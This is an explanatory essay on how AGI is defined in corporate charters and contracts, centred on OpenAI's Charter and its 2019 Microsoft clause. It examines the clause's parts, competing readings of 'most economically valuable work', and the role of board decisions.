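# AGI Definitions in Corporate Charters and Contracts: How They Can Be Made Operational and Why General Capability Is Hard to Measure

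## What an AGI clause is and the parts it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI with broad ability at or above roughly the human level, as opposed to software that does one job well. An AGI clause is a provision in a company's charter or a commercial contract that changes rights or duties once AGI exists. Only a few such clauses are public. 9to5Google described an early one, drawing on a profile of the AI laboratory DeepMind in The Economist's magazine *1843*. In the year before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed an agreement that gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might create.

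The best documented clause is the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and said it would cover its computing costs by licensing "pre-AGI technologies", which left AGI outside the deal. The clause no longer exists. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, 2026, its remaining payments to Microsoft are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) interpreted that phrase as the end of the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

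A company that writes AGI into a contract expects the technology's value, and perhaps its danger, to jump at a time nobody can predict. The parties divide the technology at that expected jump so that the company can earn money from licences without giving away too much. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI's licences were meant to fund the building of AGI and that it would refuse any licence contrary to its mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the advocacy group Not For Private Gain, points out that because Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, OpenAI also remained free not to commercialise AGI at all if that served humanity best.

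Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who write them. Such self-interest is expected in a contract, where each side bargains for wording that suits it. The criticism is stronger against a charter, which a company writes alone.

### Charters and contracts

The word "charter" can refer to two kinds of document with very different legal force. A company's legal charter is its certificate of incorporation, which the founders file with a state and which binds the directors. The OpenAI Charter is a page of principles that OpenAI published on its website in April 2018. In it, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal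 duty to act loyally in someone else's interest, but using the phrase on a web page does not by itself create one.

The difference matters when a company changes its mind. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has controlled a for-profit company since 2019. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured that company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would let the restructuring proceed, the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity is in the certificate of incorporation. The for-profit company cannot amend it without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees. The company promised to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use, and principles are easier to revise. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,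 published a new set that put less weight on AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Even a certificate binds directors more tightly under some legal forms than others. The state's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware News, 2025). Private challengers have had less success so far. Elon Musk, a former board member, sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit structure, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, without ruling on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

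OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose certificates of incorporation name a public purpose alongside profit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated purpose. The purpose's intended beneficiaries cannot enforce this duty. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) may sue over the balance. A director satisfies the duty with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest.

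That protection is strong in practice. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe a July 2026 case about MPower Financing, whose directors had approved a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The stockholders who sued conceded that the directors were disinterested and challenged only the search for a better offer. The court dismissed the claim. A board that declared AGI, or declined to, would probably get similar deference if it had informed itself and had no conflict of interest. OpenAI's certificate is stricter on safety and security questions, where its directors must consider only the mission.

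Anthropic's certificate has no AGI trigger. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic concedes that its legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public, which is partly why it set up a trust with power to elect board members.

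Unlike a charter, a contract binds the people who sign it, and each of them can take the others to court. A charter can gain this force through a contract. When OpenAI created its first for-profit arm, it had every investor and employee sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own financial stake (OpenAI, 2019).

### The six parts

To work, an AGI clause must do more than define AGI. A contract that ties a payment to drug approvals is a simpler example of the same kind of arrangement. In 2019 the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene for $74 billion. Part of the price was a contingent value right, a promise of extra money if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three of Celgene's experimental drugs in time. pharmaphorum's *BMS/Celgene merger payout evaporates as CVR deadline passes* explains that parties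 use such rights when they cannot agree on what an asset is worth.

| Part | What it settles | The Celgene payment |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which event counts | FDA approval of three named drugs by set dates |
| Admissible evidence | What the decision-maker may look at | The approvals and their dates |
| Decision-maker | Who finds that the event has happened | In effect, the FDA |
| Standard of proof | How sure the decision-maker must be | The FDA's own standard for approving a drug |
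| Dispute procedure | Who may challenge the finding, and where | A trustee for the holders, in federal court |
| Consequence | What changes | Payment for all three approvals, otherwise nothing |

The parties had to invent very little of this, because naming an FDA approval let them rely on a public agency's evidence, judgment and standard of proof. That convenience helps explain why 11 of the 19 such agreements surveyed in Gibson Dunn's *Contingent Value Rights* (2026) had approval milestones.

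The Celgene payment still ended in litigation. One drug, a lymphoma treatment known as liso-cel, was not approved by December 31, 2020, and Bristol Myers Squibb announced in its *Statement on Status of Liso-cel Application and Contingent Value Rights* that the agreement had terminated automatically. Approval came 36 days after the deadline. Former shareholders alleged in Cohen Milstein's *Corrected Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) that the company had slowed the process intentionally or recklessly. The dispute was about a party's power to influence the event, not about what "approved" meant. A separate claim for about $6.4 billion failed in 2024 because the holders had not followed the dispute procedure correctly when they appointed their trustee. They corrected the appointment and the claim was revived in December 2025, after a delay of more than a year.

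The wording of a definition can also determine who bears a risk that neither side foresaw. Gibson Dunn's guide cites *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis*, a 2026 Delaware case about a payment that depended on a specific route to FDA clearance. The court would not read other routes into the contract, so the sellers bore the risk that the route would change.

No agency issues an approval for AGI, so whoever drafts an AGI clause must supply all six parts. The best-known conditional promise in OpenAI's Charter has few of them. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. That consequence is clear enough, but for the trigger the Charter gives only a typical condition, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the specifics to later agreements. It doesn't specify who would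 estimate those odds, what evidence they would use or how anyone could object. The condition is also a forecast, which is harder to check than a finding about a system that already exists.

Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind OpenAI only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to describe what it had done to prepare to carry out the promise.

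### Operational, vague and contested definitions

A definition is operational when it states the observations and the procedure by which competent people can decide whether it applies. For example, "tall" becomes operational when it is defined as "at least 190 centimetres, measured barefoot against a fixed scale". In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing similarly replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. But people can accept the result of the game and still disagree about whether it shows thinking.

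*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much ordinary descriptions of AGI leave unspecified. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets, and those choices largely determine whether an AI system meets the description.

A definition can fail because its terms are vague or because they are contested. A vague term has no clear boundary. People can agree that tallness is a matter of height and still not know whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. The parties to a contract can fix this by picking a number. A contested term has rival meanings, so the parties must agree what to measure before a number can help. The philosopher W. B. Gallie wrote of "essentially contested concepts", mostly from politics, art and morality, which competent people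 continue to apply differently because using the term expresses approval as well as describing something. Aguilera Briones finds several features of such concepts in "intelligence", but leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions.

The term AGI is both vague and contested. The "most" in OpenAI's Charter is vague because it could mean 51% of economically valuable work or 95%. The meaning of AGI is contested even within OpenAI's own publications, which give different tests, so a system could pass one and fail another. The Charter's test is economic. The 2019 announcement of the Microsoft deal used a test of scholarship, describing a system that could reach "world-expert level" in more subjects than any single person. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

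Aguilera Briones applied different definitions of AGI to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on level of capability, a battery of mental tests modelled on human psychology, and efficiency in learning new skills. Under an economic definition it was undecided, because there was not enough data on whether AI was replacing labour. The individual verdicts carry little weight now, because one author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and AI has since advanced. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because improvements in AI do not settle which definition to use.

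A contract needs only a definition of AGI that both parties accept for their deal, even if the definition is unusual and does not settle what AGI really is. Defining AGI is harder in a charter that names humanity as its beneficiary, because humanity had no say in the wording.

### What each kind of evidence is for

Most of the evidence people offer about AGI comes from tests, and four terms recur. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. A human baseline is the score that people achieve on the same tasks. The reference class is the group those people represent, such as all adults or working professionals. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

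The harness can greatly change a model's score. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If a clause set a 90% threshold on this benchmark without naming a harness, each side could cite a score that supported its position.

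Different parts of a clause call for different kinds of evidence. Data on wages and on the tasks that make up people's jobs help define phrases like "economically valuable work". If the definition concerns ability, the obvious admissible evidence is benchmark scores alongside a human baseline from a stated reference class; if it concerns profit, the evidence is audited accounts. Repeat runs, margins of error and results from several harnesses bear on the standard of proof, since they indicate how far a score might move if someone else ran the test. Shareholdings and other financial ties bear on the choice of decision-maker. The dispute procedure requires test logs and preserved copies of the tasks so that a challenger can repeat the test. Test scores don't help set the consequence, because the parties have to negotiate what each of them should give up if AGI arrives before they know the result.

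## What "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" would mean in practice

Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft used the same wording, so its meaning once had financial consequences. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit this one with focusing on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and with offering economic value as a possible yardstick. But a lawyer or an evaluator could defend at least two readings of each of its main terms, and the readings require different evidence.

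### "Highly autonomous systems"

A system might count as highly autonomous if it can finish an assigned job without help. Under a stricter reading, it would also have to work out what needs doing next. To test unassisted work, evaluators would need only logs of how often a person stepped in. To test self-direction, they would have to give the system a broad goal, such as running a department's accounts, and leave it alone for weeks or months.

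In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman imagined a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. He expected it to need "lots of human supervision and direction". Such an agent might outperform many engineers on the code it delivers without being highly autonomous.

Autonomy can also mean permission to act alone. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". If the definition of AGI requires such permission, OpenAI could postpone AGI indefinitely by requiring a person to approve each step. Celgene's former shareholders accused Bristol Myers Squibb of abusing similar control over a drug's approval date. Evaluators can avoid this problem by removing the approval steps in a controlled trial and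 testing what the system is able to do alone.

The plural "systems" in the Charter leaves open whether one product has to do everything. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, human-level machine intelligence arrives when machines are "collectively able" to do the work, so no single product has to do it all. If the Charter is read the same way, a translation program, a tax program and a thousand other specialised products could together amount to AGI although none of them is general. That would be a strange result for something called general intelligence, but the Charter's wording permits it. A plural can also name a class of things that must each qualify individually, as in "aircraft that carry 300 passengers".

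An evaluator who favours the single-system reading would choose one version of one model in one harness and run it on the whole sample of work. Under the collective reading, the evaluator would take the best result on each task from any system. The parties to a contract would then have to agree whether competitors' systems count. The hardest case is probably a single model that runs as many copies and uses other software, which is also the case closest to current practice.

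### "Outperform humans"

Outperforming someone can mean doing better work, doing it faster or doing it for less money. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, required unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". OpenAI's Charter, published a year later, does not mention quality or cost.

Suppose a system prepares tax returns as accurately as an accountant does, in one minute and for one dollar. It outperforms the accountant on cost and speed but only matches the accountant on quality. To measure quality, evaluators would have experts grade the work without knowing who produced it. Their measure of cost would need to include the wages of anyone who checks the output and fixes mistakes. Reliability matters for both measures, because a good average score can hide rare and expensive errors. Morris and colleagues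 make a similar point about models that can write code but don't reliably get it right.

A commercial lawyer could reasonably insist that the definition account for cost, since employers do. But Altman estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, so a system could fail a cost test at launch and pass it a year later with no change in its abilities.

The word "outperform" leaves open whether a system has to do better than people in actual use or only be able to. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition based on economic value seems to imply deployment, because nobody realises the value until someone uses the system. They recommend that a demonstration of ability should be enough. Law, ethics or social resistance could keep a capable system out of a profession for years. In its 2026 survey on AI timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute chose an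 intermediate standard, requiring the system to be commercially available. The evidence would be controlled tests for ability, a product's release for availability, and data on employment and output for use. A contract that requires release or use gives the developer some control over the trigger, because the developer decides when to sell.

The natural reference class for "humans" is people who do the work for a living, because most adults cannot do skilled work such as interpreting an X-ray, and outperforming them at it would mean little. Sources differ on how good a worker the system has to beat. *Forecasting AI Progress* used the median person paid to do the task, while the Forecasting Research Institute used the professional at the 90th percentile. Morris and colleagues, who grade AI systems by level, thought OpenAI's threshold best fitted their "Exceptional" level, which is one step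 above the level that begins at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Whichever group evaluators choose, they need a baseline from people in it who have enough pay and time to do their best.

They also have to decide what tools those people may use. A lawyer in 2026 can use AI tools that a lawyer in 2018 didn't have. If people may use the system they are being compared with, it may never outperform them, because they can accept its answers and improve on them where possible. *Forecasting AI Progress* avoided much of this problem by specifying the median worker "in 2019".

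### "Most economically valuable work"

In *Vagueness in Quantity*, the linguist Solt (2010) treats "most" as vague, but not "more than half". Experiments support the contrast. *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent* (Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld et al., 2020) estimated the proportion at which each participant began to accept "most" as true, and found that it varied from person to person. A court would probably settle on more than half as the ordinary meaning. A party that wanted a higher bar could reply that a drafter who meant "more than half" would have written it. Researchers who want a high bar usually state the number, as in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)".

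A percentage is useful only if the parties know what it is a percentage of. "Economically valuable" could be a filter that removes hobbies and treats all other work equally, so evaluators would count tasks, hours or workers. It could also be a weight, so that an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing, and evaluators would add up wages or output. The grammar slightly favours the filter, though the emphasis on economic value arguably favours the weight. Either reading could exclude some abilities that people associate with intelligence. Morris and colleagues give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities without a well-defined price, although they accept that these may be reflected indirectly in book sales or a chief executive's success.

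Work can also be counted by task or by job. If every job consisted of ten equally important tasks and a system outperformed people at six of them in each job, it would outperform people at 60% of all tasks but not at any whole job. Its performance on tasks could be tested with a sample from O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. To test it on jobs, the system would have to hold a position from beginning to end, including the handovers and interruptions that no task list records.

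Experts' forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which some questions were about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others were about the full automation of all occupations. Respondents gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, about 70 years later than the equivalent date for machines that could do every task. AI has since moved much faster than most forecasters expected, so the dates themselves are of little use now, but the gap between them is still informative. If machines could do every task more cheaply, it is hard to see what would prevent the automation of the occupations made up of those tasks, and the paper calls the difference surprising and treats it as an effect of framing. A panel of experts asked to apply the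 Charter's definition might be just as sensitive to whether the question mentioned tasks or jobs.

The largest choice is whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI did not intend to include it, because the company shut down its robotics research in 2021. That is weak evidence about a charter written in 2018, especially since OpenAI still listed robotic control among the field's recent advances when it announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019. General usage is a better argument for leaving physical work out. In the Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts how common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever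 a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

The text of the Charter supports counting physical work too. A short survey of definitions by the evaluation group METR, titled *AGI*, gives the common version as matching or exceeding people across the vast majority of "cognitive tasks". OpenAI wrote "work" without limiting it to cognitive work, and people pay for a great deal of lifting, driving, cleaning and building. If physical work counts, the evidence has to include robots working in real homes, hospitals and building sites.

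### A worked example

Suppose a system outperforms people at all work done on a computer and at nothing else. In a hypothetical economy, computer-based work employs 30% of workers, makes up 40% of occupations and earns 55% of wages. If "most" means more than half, the system meets the definition when work is measured by wages, but not when it is measured by number of workers or occupations. Wages give a different result because computer workers in this economy earn, on average, nearly three times as much as everyone else.

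We can see how physical work affects the result by dividing the remaining work into physical work and in-person work that is not physical, such as counselling or classroom teaching. The last two columns give the share of work at which the system outperforms people.

| Count | Computer-based | In person, not physical | Physical | Share of all work | Share of non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
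| Workers | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30%, fails | 60%, passes |
| Occupations | 40% | 15% | 45% | 40%, fails | 73%, passes |
| Wages | 55% | 15% | 30% | 55%, passes | 79%, passes |

Leaving out physical work shrinks the total while the system's part stays the same. The share of workers, for instance, rises from 30 in 100 to 30 in 50. The system then passes on all three counts, although its abilities have not changed. It would also pass all three with physical work included if it learned to control robots well enough to outperform people at half of the physical work. Its shares would then be 55% of workers, about 63% of occupations and 70% of wages.

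A stricter meaning of "most" changes the verdicts again. With a threshold of two-thirds, the system fails on every way of counting when all work is included, and it fails when counted by workers even if physical work is excluded. At 90%, it fails in every case in the table.

A party that wanted AGI to have arrived could argue in good faith for weighting work by wages and excluding physical work, and its opponent could argue in good faith for the reverse. Counting occupations is the hardest method to defend, because a statistical agency can change the result by splitting one job title into two. Counting workers is simple, but it treats all paid work as equally valuable. Weighting by wages fits the words "economically valuable" best, although wages reflect how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. All three methods also depend on which economy the parties choose, since farmers make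 up a much larger share of the world's workers than of American workers.

The date matters as much as the place, because AI changes the prices people use to measure value. In the example, computer-based work earns 55 of every 100 dollars in wages. If competition from AI halves total pay for that work and other wages stay the same, its share falls to 27.5 dollars out of 72.5, or 38%. The system's own success would then stop it from meeting the definition by wages. A fall in pay of just over 18% would be enough to bring the share below half.

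The parties could prevent this by fixing the list of work and the wages at a base year such as 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter. But a fixed list would become outdated, because it would leave out jobs that AI creates, such as supervising AI agents, and keep jobs that hardly anyone still does. If someone had fixed a list when most people worked in farming, tractors and harvesters might now outperform humans at most of the work on it, and only the "highly autonomous" requirement would exclude them from the definition of AGI.

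### The 2019 description

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, its test for AGI was world-expert ability in more fields of study than any one person has mastered. The company compared such a system to a tool that combines the skills of Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Johann Sebastian Bach.

This description requires more depth than the Charter's but much less breadth. A world expert is far better than a median worker. But very few people reach that level in more than one or two fields (even Curie's Nobel Prizes were in only two, physics and chemistry), so a system that mastered five or six might already exceed any one human. The fields must be fields of study, which leaves out most jobs. The description doesn't require autonomy either. A tool can wait for instructions, and in the same announcement OpenAI wrote that it wanted AGI to work with people on problems that span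 several disciplines.

A hypothetical research system might be a world expert in mathematics, physics, chemistry, law, linguistics and music theory, but lose track of any project longer than a day and be unable to deal with customers. It would meet the 2019 description but fail the Charter's definition, because theorists and composers do only a tiny part of the world's paid work. An office system might do bookkeeping, scheduling, customer service, sales and routine programming a little better than the median employee and run for months without help. It could meet the Charter's definition if work is measured by wages and physical work is excluded, but it would fail the 2019 description because it is not a world expert in anything.

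In October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced discoveries by its models in mathematics, computer science and physics, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These results are good evidence of world-expert ability in parts of three disciplines. Mastery of a whole field probably also involves judging which problems matter and explaining the answers, and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the new results. The discoveries don't show whether the models can do bookkeeping, nursing or sales, which an evaluator would have to test with samples of paid work.

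### Whether OpenAI has replaced the wording

OpenAI has not revised the Charter's definition. Willison traced the text back unchanged to at least March 2019, and it was still on OpenAI's page in June 2026. Elsewhere, the company has described AGI more loosely. In *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said OpenAI generally used it to mean a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems, "at human level, in many fields". Human level is a lower bar than outperforming humans, "many" is a lower bar than "most", and Altman did not mention autonomy or paid work. In a footnote, he added that he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. By October 2026, OpenAI called AGI "a system that can solve human-level problems" in the description attached to its home page.

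OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring was an opportunity to define AGI, but the California Attorney General's memorandum contains no definition. It mentions AGI several times, including in a promise to give the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee information about AGI's safety and security. It cites the Charter by web address without attaching the text. Not For Private Gain interprets the agreements as requiring the company to adopt the Charter as its principles, although the company promised only to publish it as a description of them. Without a definition in the memorandum, anyone who needed to know what AGI means in OpenAI's mission would probably still start with the Charter.

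OpenAI's documents from 2026 make that less certain. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission without defining AGI or mentioning the Charter. Altman promises to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not say whether the new principles replace the old ones. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) cited the new principles as the ones that guide its work. Five days later, Altman and Pachocki set the goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", again without a definition. A personal product that serves its owner's wishes doesn't easily fit a definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Greg Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in September.

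A critic who wants to hold OpenAI to a demanding standard can therefore cite the Charter, which the company has never withdrawn, while OpenAI can cite its later descriptions of AGI, which are easier to meet. The Charter does not name anyone to decide which standard applies.

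## Leaving the decision to the company's board

A contract can leave "most economically valuable work" undefined and still function if it names someone to decide when the phrase applies. American courts have long dealt with such agreements, including commissions for portraits that must satisfy the buyer. The buyer decides whether the portrait is satisfactory, and courts generally ask only whether that decision was honest, though they also tend to expect it to be reasonable when outsiders can measure the thing being judged. An AGI clause that relies on a company's board works similarly, with the board's vote replacing a test.

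OpenAI's founders began discussing who should make such decisions before the company existed, according to emails from Musk's lawsuit that Field summarises in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the laboratory's technology and that five people decide how to use it whenever the right use wasn't obvious. That October he suggested a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. By September 2017 Musk had in mind a board of 12 to 16 people, in case it ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and wanted each member to have sound morals and at least a basic understanding of AI. The emails, as Field summarises them, dealt with who should decide and included little about what those people should look for.

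### The 2019 agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI kept their 2019 contract confidential until it became a trial exhibit in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract, in which AGI meant "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording is the Charter's with one useful change, from "systems" to "a system". The singular makes it hard to argue that many specialised products could together amount to AGI, but the other terms are as open to interpretation as they were in the Charter.

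The definition is the best documented part of the clause because it comes from the contract itself. Accounts of the rest come mainly from journalists and the parties' public statements. Before the exhibit appeared, WIRED reported that OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI existed, that Microsoft could object only by suing, and that the agreement stopped Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, and The Information also describe the decision as the board's.

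| Part of the clause | What it provided | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | One highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Documented: the contract's own words |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI's board | Reported: WIRED, GeekWire, The Information |
| Consequence | Microsoft gets no rights to technology after AGI | OpenAI's 2019 announcement offered only "pre-AGI technologies"; press reports agree |
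| Dispute procedure | Microsoft could sue | Reported: WIRED |
| Limit on Microsoft | No pursuit of AGI on its own | Reported: WIRED |

None of these accounts mentions what evidence the board had to consider or how sure it had to be. They also differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison describes its commercial rights as becoming null and void, while GeekWire mentions only future models. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) similarly reports that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology developed after AGI. Under Willison's version, Microsoft might have had to remove OpenAI's models from products it was already selling, whereas under GeekWire's it could have kept selling those products as they slowly became outdated. OpenAI's phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits GeekWire's version better.

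A clause that leaves the decision to the board also needs to specify whether rights change when the system meets the definition or when the board announces that it has. Suppose OpenAI finished a model in June, Microsoft put it into its products in July, and OpenAI's board declared in December that the model was AGI. Microsoft would say that it had licensed the model before any declaration. OpenAI could answer that the model had been AGI all along and so was never part of the licence.

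According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. They also expected Microsoft to earn most of its money elsewhere. GeekWire quotes a July 2019 email in which Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues that OpenAI's cap on investors' profits was larger than 90% of public companies. She expected revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, to far exceed any return on the investment.

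Microsoft also obtained some protection outside the clause. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Microsoft had no board seat and no vote on whether AGI had arrived, but OpenAI could not reorganise itself without Microsoft's agreement.

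### Reasons to declare early or late

Microsoft would have wanted a declaration of AGI to come as late as possible, or never, since it stood to lose access to the most valuable technology. If WIRED's account is right, the ban on pursuing AGI made Microsoft's position worse, because it might have had no comparable system of its own when its access ended.

An early declaration of AGI would have let OpenAI keep its newest models for itself or license them to someone else on better terms. But for several years, offending Microsoft would have been a serious risk. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified that in 2022 Altman said a $100 million revenue target was important for securing Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. By 2025 OpenAI had annual revenue of more than $20 billion and was buying computing from several suppliers, so it had less to fear from a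 quarrel with Microsoft.

The directors' duty to the mission did not clearly favour declaring AGI early or late. A director who distrusted commercial control of powerful AI might have declared early to keep it out of Microsoft's products. Another might have waited, believing that the mission needed Microsoft's money and that a premature declaration would damage OpenAI's credibility.

A vague clause can be worth money to the side that controls the declaration, even if that side never makes one. Suppose a declaration that survived in court would transfer $40 billion in value from Microsoft to OpenAI. Suppose also that, whatever the court decided, declaring would cost OpenAI $15 billion in legal fees and lost investment, and the fight would cost Microsoft $5 billion. If both sides put the chance of the declaration surviving at 50%, OpenAI would gain $5 billion on average by declaring (half of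 40, minus 15), and Microsoft would lose $25 billion on average (half of 40, plus 5). Both would be better off if OpenAI agreed not to declare in return for a concession from Microsoft worth between $5 billion and $25 billion.

In this example, OpenAI would lose money by declaring AGI if its chance of success were below 37.5%, so Microsoft could ignore a threat to do so. A precise definition would usually push that chance close to 0% or 100%, leaving less to bargain over. Judges who readily deferred to the board would raise OpenAI's chance of success and make an early declaration more attractive.

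The 2025 renegotiation looks more like this kind of bargain than like a finding about technology. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit company, and a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of the year. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. The two companies settled the restructuring and the AGI clause in the same agreement. Microsoft gained rights to models developed after AGI, while OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services and agreed to let an outside panel check any declaration of AGI. Outsiders can't tell what each side gave up for the change to the clause, because the companies were trading so many other things at once. OpenAI's board never declared AGI while the clause was in force.

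### Whether a board is a good judge

The board's flexibility is an advantage, because people who write a test for a future technology tend to base it on the technology they know. In 2017 OpenAI's most prominent project was an effort to beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2, and Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". A test written that year might well have involved games, and a system that played Dota 2 superbly but could do nothing else might then have passed it and ended Microsoft's licence. A board could have recognised that such a system was not AGI, and could also have recognised AGI in a form that nobody had predicted.

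A board can also ask for evidence that no outsider has, such as the results of unreleased models, records of failed projects and the opinions of the engineers who built the system. But directors have to know what to ask for, and OpenAI's directors were not always well informed. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were on the board when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, testified that they had no advance notice and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Toner was not surprised because she had become "used to the board not being very informed". Altman says that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology. A board that can miss a product launch could also miss an internal result that bears on AGI, unless the contract requires the company to report it.

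The mission is the best reason to trust a board in OpenAI's position more than an ordinary company's. According to the term sheet for prospective investors that Altman sent to Musk in August 2018, the nonprofit directors' fiduciary duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit". Altman wrote in the accompanying email that he did not plan to take equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted". On paper, the directors who would have decided whether AGI had arrived owed no fiduciary duty to Microsoft or any other investor.

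In November 2023 the board showed that it could act independently by dismissing Altman without consulting Microsoft. Nadella learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did. Many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire them, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion. Altman was back within five days. The dispute was about Altman's candour with the board, not AGI, but the employees and Microsoft could have put the same pressure on a board that declared AGI against management's wishes. The board's legal right to decide gives it less power if the people who build the technology can move to Microsoft, the other party to the contract.

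The episode also gave Microsoft a say in choosing the directors who would decide. While Altman was negotiating his return, he sent the names of possible directors to Nadella, to Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott and to its president Brad Smith. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reports that Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates and approving others, and that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think safety was the challenge. Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

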